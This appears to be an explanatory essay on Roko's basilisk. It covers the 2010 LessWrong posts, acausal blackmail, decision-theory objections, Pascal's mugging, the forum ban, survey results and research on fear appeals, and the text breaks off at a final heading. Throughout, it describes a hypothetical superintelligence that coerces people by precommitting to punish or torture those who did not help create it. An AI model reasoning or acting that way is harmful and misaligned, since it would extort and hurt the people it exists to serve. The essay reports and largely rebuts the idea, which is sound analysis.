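# Fear of punishment by a future AI: whether it motivates, and how arguments from fear have been received in AI alignment

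## What is the argument that a future AI would punish those who did not help?

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. It concludes that such an AI, even a benevolent one, might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help to bring it about. A user called Roko posted it on the internet forum LessWrong in July 2010. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, a commenter noticed a likeness to a David Langford story in which an image kills whoever sees it. In early 2011 another user named the idea after the basilisk, a serpent in European legend that kills with a look. A plainer name is the punishment argument. It assumes that people who foresee the punishment will give money out of fear.

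Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on rationality and AI. Many of its users worry about existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. They count superintelligence among the most serious, unless somebody first works out how to make AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. That work is now called AI alignment, though in 2010 the forum's users spoke of building a "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky's research organisation, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took donations to fund this work, so how to get people to give, and to keep giving, was a practical question on the forum.

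### The altruist's burden

Roko addressed that question in a post on 22 July 2010, "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". He argued that people in a market do useful things for strangers because the strangers pay them, but charity does not reward donors in proportion to the good they do.

He then borrowed an idea from public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats voters, politicians and lobbies as self-interested. Its standard example is a subsidy that earns a few producers a fortune and costs each taxpayer pennies, so the producers lobby hard for it and the taxpayers don't bother to object. A very generous donor creates the opposite situation. Her gift spreads a tiny benefit over billions of people, who will never notice her, but takes a good deal of money and attention away from her friends, partner and children, who notice at once and have good reason to push back. An unusual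 cause such as existential risk makes this worse, because friends find the donor weird and possible partners keep their distance.

Roko's evidence was thin, as he partly admitted. He described an unnamed, important person in the existential-risk movement whose partner had pressed them to be less involved for the sake of the relationship, and he mentioned friction with his own family and friends. He also cited psychology experiments in which researchers put people in a romantic frame of mind. Men then spent more on showy luxuries and helped more when they could look heroic or dominant, while women helped more in public but not in private. He considered each of these only a small amount of evidence. According to RationalWiki, several donors' partners threatened to leave them over the couple's money, but Roko's post describes one case, in which the partner complained about involvement.

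A commenter objected that partners resent any time and money spent elsewhere, whether or not the purpose is altruistic. Roko replied that this did not change his conclusion. He was right, because he needed only the claim that people who give lose something and are not compensated for it.

He was partly answering another user, who had argued that the self-respect people gain from careful giving makes up for the money they give. Roko thought a small gift to almost any charity gives the same good feeling for far less money. He wrote that the reason to give a lot is that you already want to do good, which is not an extra reason. His first post therefore offered altruists no motive beyond their altruism, but the post he published the next day offered an additional one.

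### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko called it "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it within about four hours, so later writers have worked from copies. The anthropologist Beth Singler, for instance, cites one that RationalWiki hosted in her article *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018). Laid out in order, with some steps that Roko left implicit, the argument goes like this:

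1. People succeed in building a superintelligence that wants what is good for humanity. Roko had in mind a proposal of Yudkowsky's, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which the AI would pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further.
2. Such an AI has reason to wish that it had existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and wars and hunger go on, while nobody has built it.
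3. It cannot reach back and change the past. But people in the past could guess what it would do. So it precommits, which means that it binds itself in advance to a course of action that may later be costly. It will punish everyone who "knew about existential risks but who didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" to the cause.
4. People foresee this and give more, which makes a good outcome likelier.
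5. A utilitarian, who adds up benefits and harms across everyone, could find the bargain acceptable, since the punished are few and the beneficiaries many. Roko himself called the punishment unjust, and "oh-so-very utilitarian".

The argument depends most on step 3, which looks wrong at first sight. By the time the AI exists, the donations have or haven't arrived, and hurting people can't change that. Roko's answer came from the decision theory that LessWrong's users were discussing at the time, much of which grew out of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. In the puzzle, a near-perfect predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would take both. The money is already in place when the player chooses, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000.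 Yet the players who take only the opaque box are the ones who get the million. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory so that an agent following it would get the million too. Roughly, such an agent chooses as though it were deciding both its own act and every accurate prediction of that act.

In the punishment argument, the AI takes the player's place and a donor in 2010 takes the predictor's. Carrying out the punishment is like giving up the $1,000, because the AI loses something and changes nothing that has already happened. But if the donor can tell that this AI would punish anyway, she will foresee the punishment and give money to avoid it, decades before anyone switches the AI on. An AI that cared only about what its acts cause would gain nothing by punishing anyone, and a donor who knew this would have no reason to fear it. Forum members call this acausal blackmail, a supposed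 threat that works only because the victim predicts the threatener, with no contact between them. Roko did not invent the idea. According to *Roko's basilisk*, Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong author, had written about acausal blackmail in March 2010, and by July people inside the Singularity Institute were discussing something close to the punishment argument.

The donor may also die before the AI can punish her. In that case, the AI would simulate her to work out how she would behave, then punish the simulation for that behavior. This frightens her only if she regards a faithful copy of her mind as herself. Yudkowsky has defended that view at length, but many people reject it. If she rejects it, she would expect only that someone very like her will suffer, which might move her out of pity rather than fear.

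On the donor's side the incentive comes down to one comparison. Let *p* be the chance that such an AI will exist and will punish her if she holds back, *H* the harm it would do her, and *C* what it costs her to give everything she can spare. If giving everything removes the danger, she has a selfish reason to do it when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Some months later Roko put the chance of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500. At those odds, the threat outweighs the lost income only if the punishment is more than 500 times as bad, which prolonged torture easily is. The threat has force only because *H* is so large, and the person telling the story can make *H* as large as he likes. Whether *p* should be anywhere near 1 in 500 is a separate question, and most of the forum's users thought the argument failed.

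### Why readers of the argument were most exposed

A threat cannot move people who have never heard of it, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing them. Roko concluded that the world after the AI's arrival might be one of "fun and plenty" for everybody who had ignored existential risk, and a living hell for many of those who had worked to reduce it, "say, the least generous half". He also suggested that someone who thinks the argument through and gives more to escape punishment shows that the threat works on them, which makes the AI even more likely to want to use it.

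The incentives are backwards, because someone who has never thought about AI is safe, while a donor who gives away a third of her income after reading Roko's post is in danger. Anyone who explains the argument to a friend puts the friend at risk too, and commenters complained that Roko had just done this to them. This explains the comparison with an image that kills whoever looks at it, and the forum's habit of discussing the post as an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading information. It also makes the threat an awkward way to raise money. The easiest protection is never to learn about existential risk, so a person who half suspects what is coming has a reason to stay away from the field.

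Roko's proposed solution gives the post its title. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. You commit to giving all your winnings to AI research, then buy a lottery ticket. In some branch, a copy of you wins and donates a fortune. Roko held that this counted as keeping your side of the bargain with the AI, even though in nearly every branch you lose, keep your salary and stay on good terms with your family. You would therefore avoid both the AI's punishment for not giving and the penalties that friends and partners impose for giving. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing all this, Roko answered "sure".

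Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so on average across the branches, the buyer gives less to research than the price of the ticket. An AI that cared about how much help it had received overall would credit the buyer with only a dollar or two. The trick works only if the AI gives full credit for the one branch where the buyer wins and ignores the rest.

### The conclusion Roko drew

Roko meant the argument as an objection to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for Friendly AI. He described a benevolent AI that torments its half-hearted supporters, and concluded that nobody should build an AI of that design. In the comments he wrote that the plan for Friendly AI should change from CEV to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". He also agreed with a commenter that threats of torture were more likely to provoke a mob with pitchforks than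 to bring in donations.

Popular versions usually reverse Roko's point and present the threat as a reason to help build the AI. The essay *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* covers only the blackmail, describing the basilisk as a thing "threatening to punish you for not working hard enough to make it exist". RationalWiki's article opens similarly, with a comparison to Pascal's wager and the suggestion that people should support such projects financially, although it later reports that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV. The reversal is easy to make because Roko asserted a conditional, that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who knew and gave too little. Someone who believes this can respond by giving more or by trying to stop the project. Fear of the punishment pushes people towards giving, and the lottery trick is advice on how to comply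 cheaply, so a reader who stopped there could miss that Roko wanted the project changed.

### Threats and warnings

A threat is an agent's announcement that it will harm you unless you do as it wants, as when a mugger demands your wallet. A warning is a report of a danger that the speaker would not cause, as when a geologist tells a village that the hillside above it is about to slide. The punishment argument concerns a threat, whereas talk of human extinction from AI is a warning. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what they expect to happen and hope to prevent.

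Roko's post was strictly speaking a warning about a threat that he thought a future AI might make. By the argument's own logic, though, the warning could still expose readers to that threat, because a threat of this sort can reach its victims only through people who think of it or pass it on.

The distinction affects what a frightened person should do. A mugger can call off the harm, and he has a reason to make threats only as long as people pay, so a policy of never paying can make sense. No such policy can stop a landslide, so villagers living below an unstable hillside should move.

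The difference between extinction and targeted punishment also affects motive, because of the altruist's burden. Extinction would kill a generous donor along with everyone else. Her gift lowers her own risk only slightly, and her family still resents it, so even a strong fear for her own life gives her little selfish reason to donate. The punishing AI would single out individuals and spare those who had given. If people believed in it, the threat would motivate charity roughly as Roko said wages motivate ordinary work, by attaching a private consequence to a public benefit.

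People still conflate the punishment argument with the case for expecting AI to cause extinction. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* links the basilisk to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a single sentence because the basilisk appeared on the website of one of the book's authors. That author rejected the punishment argument, and its premises about copies, predictions and blackmail are not needed in the case for expecting extinction.

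## How did the AI safety community answer the punishment argument?

Commenters on LessWrong promptly rejected Roko's reasoning. Yudkowsky gave the fullest public answer to it four years later, in a 2014 Reddit thread, and people on LessWrong still rely on that answer. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, quoted it at length for newcomers whom the idea had frightened.

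Yudkowsky argued that a future AI would have no reason to carry out the threat, and that no one knows enough about such an AI for the threat to work. In 2010 he had also told Roko that people should ignore such blackmail, because a blackmailer gains nothing from a victim who won't give in. Most people first object that punishing would be pointless, but that is the easiest of these objections to answer.

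### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Once the AI exists, no punishment can change what people gave. If it torments a simulation of someone who gave too little, it gains nothing and uses computing power that it could have put toward its goals. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the idea.

The objection rests on causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, which rates an act by its effects. An AI that followed this theory would not carry out the threatened punishment.

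But a superintelligence might not follow causal decision theory. Philosophers have long argued over the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who follow causal decision theory both defect and get $1 each. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. You can then only get $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating looks like the sensible choice.

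Logical decision theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, recommend cooperating with the copy because the same reasoning produces both choices. If a donor in 2010 had an accurate model of the AI, the AI could treat her forecast much as a player treats the copy's move. Yudkowsky admitted this, writing that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are implicitly challenges to the obvious reason for dismissing Roko's threat. His own theory was one of those challenges.

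*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (Horosphere, 2026) quotes a reply from another user, Tailcalled, that saves part of the objection. An AI that reasons causally at first may notice that it would do better in future deals if others trusted it to keep its promises and carry out its threats, and it may rewrite itself to do so. Tailcalled pointed out that this motive covers only deals that begin after the rewriting. The donors of 2010 made their guesses long before then, so the AI has no causal reason to apply the new policy to them.

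That seems right for an AI that starts with causal decision theory, but its designers might not want it to start there. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a puzzle called retro blackmail, in which a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI's original source code and works out what the original would do before deciding whether to blackmail the AI. The AI can rewrite itself but can't alter the researcher's copy, so a causal reasoner sees no benefit in resolving to refuse. The paper offers the case as a reason to care how an AI handles predictions based on its past. Designers who agreed might build an AI that used a logical decision theory from the start, and Tailcalled's point would not apply to it.

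### What a donor would have to know

In Roko's argument, the donor has the role that the predictor has in Newcomb's problem. That predictor is nearly perfect, but the donor is a terrible one, because nobody has written the AI's code yet and she can only imagine an AI that punishes her.

She would presumably have imagined the same thing even if the real AI were going to be merciful, because her picture comes from a forum post that reads the same either way. The AI's actual decision therefore has no effect on how much money she gives, and punishing her would gain it nothing even under a logical decision theory. Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get blackmailed in this way, even on purpose.

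He added that a blackmailing AI would much rather bluff. It does best if people in the past believe in the punishment and pay, and it then saves the resources it would have used to punish those who didn't. To rule out a bluff, a donor would need to know the AI well enough to tell a real threat from an empty one. Two AIs that could study each other closely might reach that confidence, and they would have a good reason to try if the reward was mutual cooperation. A person has no such reason, because she would be working hard to help a blackmailer make its threat credible.

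Raemon likewise argues that simulating an AI closely enough to strike a specific, conditional deal with it would take an enormous brain. Raemon would want one at least the size of a planet before trying, and says that a human who vaguely pictures a future AI comes nowhere near simulating it that closely.

That version of the objection is weaker than Yudkowsky's. In *Acausal normalcy*, which Raemon quotes as reassurance, Andrew Critch argues that agents who can't communicate would mostly not simulate each other, since short arguments or proofs about what the other would do take far less computation. One anxious reader replied that this made the idea a bit more scary. The reader had a point, because if a short argument is enough, having a small brain doesn't protect anyone. People are still protected by not knowing how the AI works, since a proof about what it will do has to start from facts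 that nobody has about a machine that doesn't exist. Critch, who has proved theorems on whether such trades are feasible, believes that no powerful information hazard about them survives careful reasoning.

### Refusing to pay

In his reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said the obvious policy was to accept every acausal trade that leaves both sides better off and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out a later logical decision theory, explains why refusing might leave someone better off. In its example, a blackmailer who can predict people's behaviour is deciding whether to target Fiona, who follows the theory. Once she has received a blackmail letter, paying may look cheaper than refusing. But Fiona compares two hypothetical cases, one in which her way of deciding leads her to pay and one in which it leads her to refuse. If it led her to pay,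 the blackmailer would foresee that and target her repeatedly. She is therefore disposed to refuse, and the blackmailer leaves her alone. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, gets blackmailed and complains that predictors punish rationality.

The same thing can be written as a sum from the AI's side. Suppose it is settling on a policy of punishing everyone who knew about it and didn't help. Let *r* be the share of those people who comply because of the threat, *G* the gain to the AI from each one who does, and *k* the cost of each punishment. The policy pays only if

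*r* × *G* > (1 − *r*) × *k*.

If nobody complies, *r* is 0. The left side vanishes and the AI loses *k* on every person it punishes.

If some people comply, whether the threat is worth making depends on how much the AI loses by carrying out each punishment. Suppose it gains *G* = 10,000 from each person who complies and loses *k* = 100 for each person it punishes. If 5% of people comply, the AI gains 500 per person threatened and loses 95, so the threat is well worth making. If only 0.5% comply, it gains 50 and loses 99.5. The break-even point is a little under 1%. If *k* is only 1, which may not be unreasonable for a superintelligence, the AI breaks even with about one complier in 10,000.

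Fiona's case differs from Roko's because her blackmailer predicts her individually, so her refusal protects her whatever other people do. Roko's AI threatens many people at once. If it can't tell in advance who will refuse, a few frightened people could make the threat worthwhile for the AI, and the people who refused would suffer for it. Refusal is a complete defence only if the threatener can predict who will refuse, or if almost everybody refuses.

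But the sum leaves out people who respond to a threat by fighting back. Roko wanted to change the AI's design, and if even a few others worked effectively toward the same end, the AI could lose more from their opposition than it gained from frightened donors. A bluffing AI would also collect all of *r* × *G* without spending *k*, so even a profitable threat gives the AI no reason to punish anybody unless donors can detect a bluff.

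### Pascal's wager and the rival punisher

A reader who accepts most of this may still worry that the punishment would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should count. RationalWiki compares the punishment argument to Pascal's wager, which rests on the same reasoning. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it is rational to act as if God exists, because a believer who is right gains heaven and one who is wrong loses only some time and effort.

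Pascal's wager relies on an infinitely good heaven, and infinite values cause problems in expected-value calculations. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with a finite version called Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger threatens astronomical harm unless the victim hands over something small. In the paper's example, a stranger tells an AI that wants only paperclips that he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a tiny amount of resources. If the AI multiplies harm by probability, a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threat is real could be enough to make it comply.

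The same calculation can be applied to the punishment argument. If the punishing AI has a 1 in a billion chance of existing and would inflict 10¹² units of harm, the expected harm is 10¹² divided by a billion, or 1,000 units. If obeying it would mean losing only 100 units, obeying seems worthwhile.

The calculation includes only one possible AI. There could also be an AI that punishes people for having helped, perhaps because a competing group built it, or because it detests people who give in to threats. Pascal's critics raise the same objection when they suggest a god who rewards honest doubters and punishes those who worship out of self-interest. Suppose this second AI is 95% as likely as the first and would inflict the same harm. Obeying then prevents an expected harm of 1,000 but exposes you to an expected harm of 950. The gain falls from 1,000 to 50, which is less than the 100 you give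 up by obeying.

Two published versions of the threat conflict. Roko's AI would punish people who withheld money from efforts to reduce existential risk. Horosphere argues that a rational person who feared the basilisk would speed up AI progress, and suggests that someone who couldn't do so directly might resign from a job in alignment research. A donor who obeyed Roko's AI by funding safety work could therefore be disobeying Horosphere's. In an exchange that Horosphere describes, another user, Interstice, made the point more generally, arguing that so many possible AIs would be competing for influence over the people who might build them that nobody could make an informed choice to obey one. Each AI would also have a reason to punish people who obeyed another.

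Horosphere answers that AIs clever enough to blackmail people across time should also be able to coordinate with each other. They might be, but they would need to agree on a single demand, and a person living before any of them exists would need to know what that demand was.

The rival punisher is a good reply to the bare wager, but a larger threat can defeat it. If the harm rises from 10¹² to 10¹³ and nothing else changes, obeying avoids 10,000 in expected harm and adds 9,500 from the rival. The net gain of 500 again outweighs the sacrifice of obeying. For the objection to hold, the rival would have to be at least 99% as likely as the original punisher. Since a storyteller can keep adding zeros to the harm, the objection eventually needs the two AIs to be equally likely, and nobody can show that they are. Horosphere thinks they aren't, because a mugger's claim about the whole universe is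 one of countless equally wild claims, whereas the basilisk would come from our own planet, within a few decades, and from the work of the people it threatened.

This calls into question the method of multiplying a barely imaginable harm by a probability that nobody can estimate. Someone who makes decisions this way can be manipulated by anyone with a sufficiently alarming story. The 2020 paper suggests that an AI might change its own goals to make itself immune to such muggings. People mostly resist them by ignoring them, though theorists of rational choice have not yet agreed on when that is justified.

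### Could some version still work?

Horosphere's post is the fullest recent attempt to show that one could. LessWrong users disliked it, leaving it with a score of −8. The post begins by dropping the assumption that the AI is benevolent. Yudkowsky had always thought it obvious that an AI pursuing humanity's considered wishes wouldn't torture people, since torture is contrary to those wishes. Horosphere instead considers any superintelligence whose existence furthers its own goals, which includes most of the misaligned AIs that LessWrong users worry about.

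Horosphere proposes that the AI could punish in only a few randomly chosen possible worlds and still frighten people in all of them, which would make *k* in the sum above very small. As for refusal, many people remain disturbed by the basilisk even after reading every reassurance, so *r* probably isn't zero. A person who has already thought the argument through may also be too late to become someone whom threats can't move. A commenter on Raemon's post observed that understanding a decision theory is different from being able to act on it. This gap makes people worse at reliably refusing, but also worse at the exact reasoning that the threat requires.

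Horosphere says that a donor needs to understand only how a superintelligent AI would decide whether to punish her, not its whole mind, and that this reasoning is simple enough to fit in a forum post.

The case is stronger if predictions can be imprecise. With the prizes in Newcomb's problem, players who take only the opaque box do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A donor's vague idea of the AI may likewise be accurate enough. A commenter on Raemon's post made a similar point, asking whether real torture might be worth the resources if it raised the chance of cooperation even slightly. When *G* is 10,000 and *k* is 1, an increase of one hundredth of a percentage point would make up for the resources used.

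But there has to be an increase, and it is hard to see where one would come from. Newcomb's predictor has some way of finding out about the player, but the donor has no way of finding out about the AI. She knows an argument that an AI might act on, but not whether any AI will. Horosphere considers that an AI might work through the argument and then reject it, and replies that the human would then have been wrong to think the argument sound. That seems to concede Yudkowsky's point, since the human can't tell which case she is in. Fear could even go along with a lower chance of punishment, because if enough people fear a punishing AI, AI builders may take special care not to make one.

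The AI would also have to take into account others like itself. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room of adults, some friendly and some not, who have norms and laws among themselves. Distant civilisations that reason about one another might settle on rules against extortion. Horosphere accepts that such rules would probably exist but doubts that they would protect humans, given how people treat animals that can't argue for themselves. There is little evidence for either view, and Raemon admits that the subject is unsettled.

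The theory of refusing blackmail is unfinished too. Nobody has proved either that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail or that one always resists it. There is no agreed formal definition of a situation free of blackmail. Yudkowsky's policy of accepting trades and ignoring threats requires a way to tell them apart, but one commenter told Horosphere that trade and blackmail are indistinguishable in pure logic. In ordinary life we compare an offer with what would have happened if the other party had left us alone. It isn't clear what that comparison means for two agents who never meet.

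Fiona is safe because the blackmailer looks at her policy before deciding. If a blackmailer first binds itself to punish whatever she does, her refusal comes too late to deter it. Yudkowsky has sketched an answer using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Suppose $5 is fair and the other player insists on $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding $6 earns slightly less on average than asking for the fair $5. He expects the correct version of this reasoning to hold in all such cases, but he has not shown that it does.

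These gaps matter more for dealings between AIs than for anything people face today. One commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about the period after AI arrives, when the parties could know a lot about each other.

Yudkowsky has said that he knows of other obstacles to the basilisk but won't describe them, in case somebody finds a way around them. Horosphere wonders whether he is merely being reassuring. Objections that nobody else can examine shouldn't count for much, but the published ones are enough to make the threat very improbable. It works only if the AI reasons in the right way and chooses not to bluff, ordinary people's forecasts somehow track what it will do, enough people give in, and no rival demands the opposite.

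Horosphere's own conclusion doesn't depend on the threat being probable. Horosphere argues that no single objection is decisive, and that someone who had given the basilisk a 0.1% chance and then found themselves being tortured would wish they had obeyed. This is Pascal's mugging again, although Horosphere tries to distinguish the two. If the torture is bad enough to settle the question at any probability, the details of decision theory hardly matter.

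### The deletion and the ban

Very little of this debate was possible on LessWrong in 2010. Yudkowsky answered Roko's post with an angry comment, partly in capitals, calling Roko an idiot and warning people not to think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the AIs a motive to do it. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from the forum. The ban lasted until 2015.

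Outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk, which is understandable because the capitalised parts of his comment read like a warning of real and immediate danger. In the same comment, however, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to imagine such an AI knew enough detail for the threat to work, and he wasn't sure that he did. He later explained that he had thought Roko's scenario plainly wrong, but feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him putting such punishment at "probability ~0" and calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

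The ban drew attention to what it was meant to hide, an example of the Streisand effect. Within a few months, an anonymous editor had added the affair to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong and assured readers that the forum's users really believed in the idea. The users couldn't easily reply because the ban covered them too. For several years RationalWiki was the main source on the subject, and its editors had misread Roko as arguing for Yudkowsky's project. Journalists picked up the story from there.

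In 2014 the webcomic xkcd joked about the basilisk, and forum users discussed the damage in a thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One user thought that Yudkowsky's reaction had spread the idea and hurt LessWrong's reputation, and that he could have foreseen both. Another said he couldn't fairly complain that people learned of it from RationalWiki after he had censored it for years. A popular suggestion was to raise money for his institute by selling plush basilisks, which supporters thought would also stop people from mocking it for fearing the idea.

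Yudkowsky's own conduct still caused him trouble. His long reply on Reddit attacked RationalWiki, which the comic hadn't mentioned, and Reddit's moderators temporarily removed it. In the LessWrong thread, a user complained that Yudkowsky had thrown people out of a Facebook group without warning after they discussed an article about the basilisk. Yudkowsky said he was removing stupid comments in general, and that basilisk mockery was a legitimate target. Another user said the timing looked awkward.

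One notorious failure doesn't prove that deleting dangerous ideas never works, since successful deletions go unnoticed. Keeping the ban after the idea had spread was a clearer mistake. By then the ban did little to stop people from hearing about the basilisk, and it kept those with the best objections from publishing them where newcomers would look.

Gwern Branwen, a writer and long-standing member of LessWrong, reported that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He was amused that everyone seemed to know all about the people it had harmed without having met any. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* found that 1,055 of 1,469 respondents (71.8%) thought Roko's argument was incorrect. Another 339 (23.1%) thought it was correct but that, for other reasons, its conclusions didn't apply. Only 75 (5.1%) called it correct without qualification, and eight of those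 had said elsewhere in the survey that they didn't know what the argument was. The survey's organiser pointed out that a few people will say yes to almost anything, and had expected no more than a couple of per cent to give that answer.

So Gwern was roughly right, although nearly a quarter of respondents found some merit in the reasoning but rejected its conclusion. That attitude is common among people who study the subject. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, and says they aren't worried about extortion and mostly get on with their lives.

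Roko himself came to regret the post, according to IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk*. In March 2025 he returned to the subject in public, appearing under his full name, Roko Mijic, on Doom Debates, a programme about the risk of extinction from AI. The host, Liron Shapira, called the episode *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*, but the title is Shapira's and is weak evidence of Roko's considered view. Shapira summarises Roko's position as being that alignment is an easy problem, that the fighting and chaos around building superintelligence pose a high risk in the near term, and that humanity's course without AI is riskier still. The dangers in this summary come from people and their conflicts, whereas in 2010 Roko had worried about what a successfully aligned AI might do to its supporters.

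### Did the strangeness drive people away?

Some people on the forum worried less about whether the basilisk was true than about how it made them look. They connected it with an argument by Peter Hurford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, that each of us has a limited number of "weirdness points". Listeners will put up with one strange idea from an otherwise sensible person, but if the same person defends veganism, anarchism and mind-body dualism together, they will decide that he likes strange ideas and stop weighing any of them. By 2010 people on LessWrong were already asking newcomers to take superintelligence and acausal trade seriously, and a future AI that tortures people was a lot to add to those ideas.

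The blogger Ozy Frantz replied that saving up weirdness points can backfire. If you agree with your audience for years and then publish a passionate defence of insects, they will think you have gone mad. A writer who has been openly odd all along attracts readers who don't mind oddness. Katja Grace, a researcher who also writes about AI, thought the benefits and drawbacks varied with the group and its goals.

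Whether the basilisk helped or hurt recruitment to AI alignment depends on which recruits the field needed. It might well put off a conventional computer scientist who was considering working on the problem. It might also attract people who enjoy unorthodox puzzles, and a young field with few researchers could use some of them. Nobody seems to have counted either group.

One respondent to the 2016 LessWrong survey found the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting" but thought the rest of the site far too useful to throw away. Another complained that people inside and outside LessWrong had focused so much on how ridiculous it was that they never considered more plausible ideas about acausal trade. Both were still close enough to the forum to fill in its survey, and the results wouldn't include anyone who read about the basilisk in 2010 and never returned.

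## Does fear of a remote and uncertain punishment change what people do?

Roko assumed that people who foresaw the punishment would give money to avoid it. The objections from decision theory don't settle whether they would, because people sometimes act on empty threats and sometimes ignore real dangers. The closest evidence comes from research on other fears. Psychologists have tested frightening messages, mostly about health. Criminologists have studied the threat of prison, and psychologists of religion have studied whether people who believe in a punishing God behave better.

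### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

A fear appeal is a message, such as a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, that tries to change people's behaviour by showing them a harm they could suffer. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

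In many early experiments, a more frightening message persuaded people better, but in others it persuaded them less or even had the opposite of the intended effect. Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, tried to explain both outcomes with the extended parallel process model. In this model, a person first judges how bad the threatened harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If she decides that it is minor or won't affect her, she ignores the message.

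If the threat worries her, she then judges whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether she can take it (self-efficacy). If she believes both, she controls the danger by doing what the message recommends. Otherwise she is still frightened, so she controls her fear instead. According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, people who can do nothing about a risk distance themselves from it emotionally or deny it.

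Suppose a man whose father died of bowel cancer gets a leaflet about the disease. If the leaflet explains that a simple home test catches most cases early, he can act on his worry and will probably take the test. If it describes only the disease and his raised risk, he may throw it away and avoid the subject for months. He is equally frightened in both cases. Witte's explanation was that people accept a message because of their beliefs about the threat and the remedy, and that fear by itself leads them to reject it.

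### How much fear appeals change

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled the largest collection of experiments on the subject, with 248 samples from 127 articles and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The experimenters measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and *Appealing to Fear* averaged these into one score for each sample.

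The average effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.29 means that a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

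Fear appeals worked in nearly every condition the meta-analysis covered, and on average they didn't backfire in any of them. They worked about twice as well when the message included a statement about efficacy (an effect size of 0.43, against 0.21 without one). Messages that recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, also had an effect size of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages that recommended a habit, such as regular exercise. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall average, because experiments about vaccination differ from experiments about exercise in many other ways.

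Messages that stressed the severity of a harm but not the audience's own risk did little to change behaviour, and may have had no effect (the confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.08 to 0.42). When messages stressed both, the interval ran from 0.24 to 0.63.

The most frightening messages also did no better than moderate ones (*d* = −0.05) in the 21 samples where researchers had used at least three levels of fear. The interval is wide, from −0.34 to 0.24, so the most frightening messages could still be somewhat better or worse. But the result doesn't support the idea that a communicator can keep increasing compliance by describing something worse.

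Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those, the messages raised fear by *d* = 1.00, a large effect, but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. Most measurements also came soon after the message. Of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted by timing, researchers measured 194 on the same day as the message and only 27 more than two weeks later. A threat meant to make someone donate for decades would have to work for far longer.

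In a 1974 experiment from the same collection, Smart and Fejer tested warnings about drugs. Warnings about marijuana did nothing to discourage either users or non-users (*d* = −0.17 and −0.05), but a warning about a fictional drug had a very large effect (*d* = 1.66). This suggests that people are easiest to frighten when, as with the fictional drug, they have no experience to set against the warning and don't have to give anything up to avoid the danger. Roko's readers had no experience of superintelligence either, which might have made them easier to frighten, but he was asking them to give up all their spare income.

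### The dispute over efficacy

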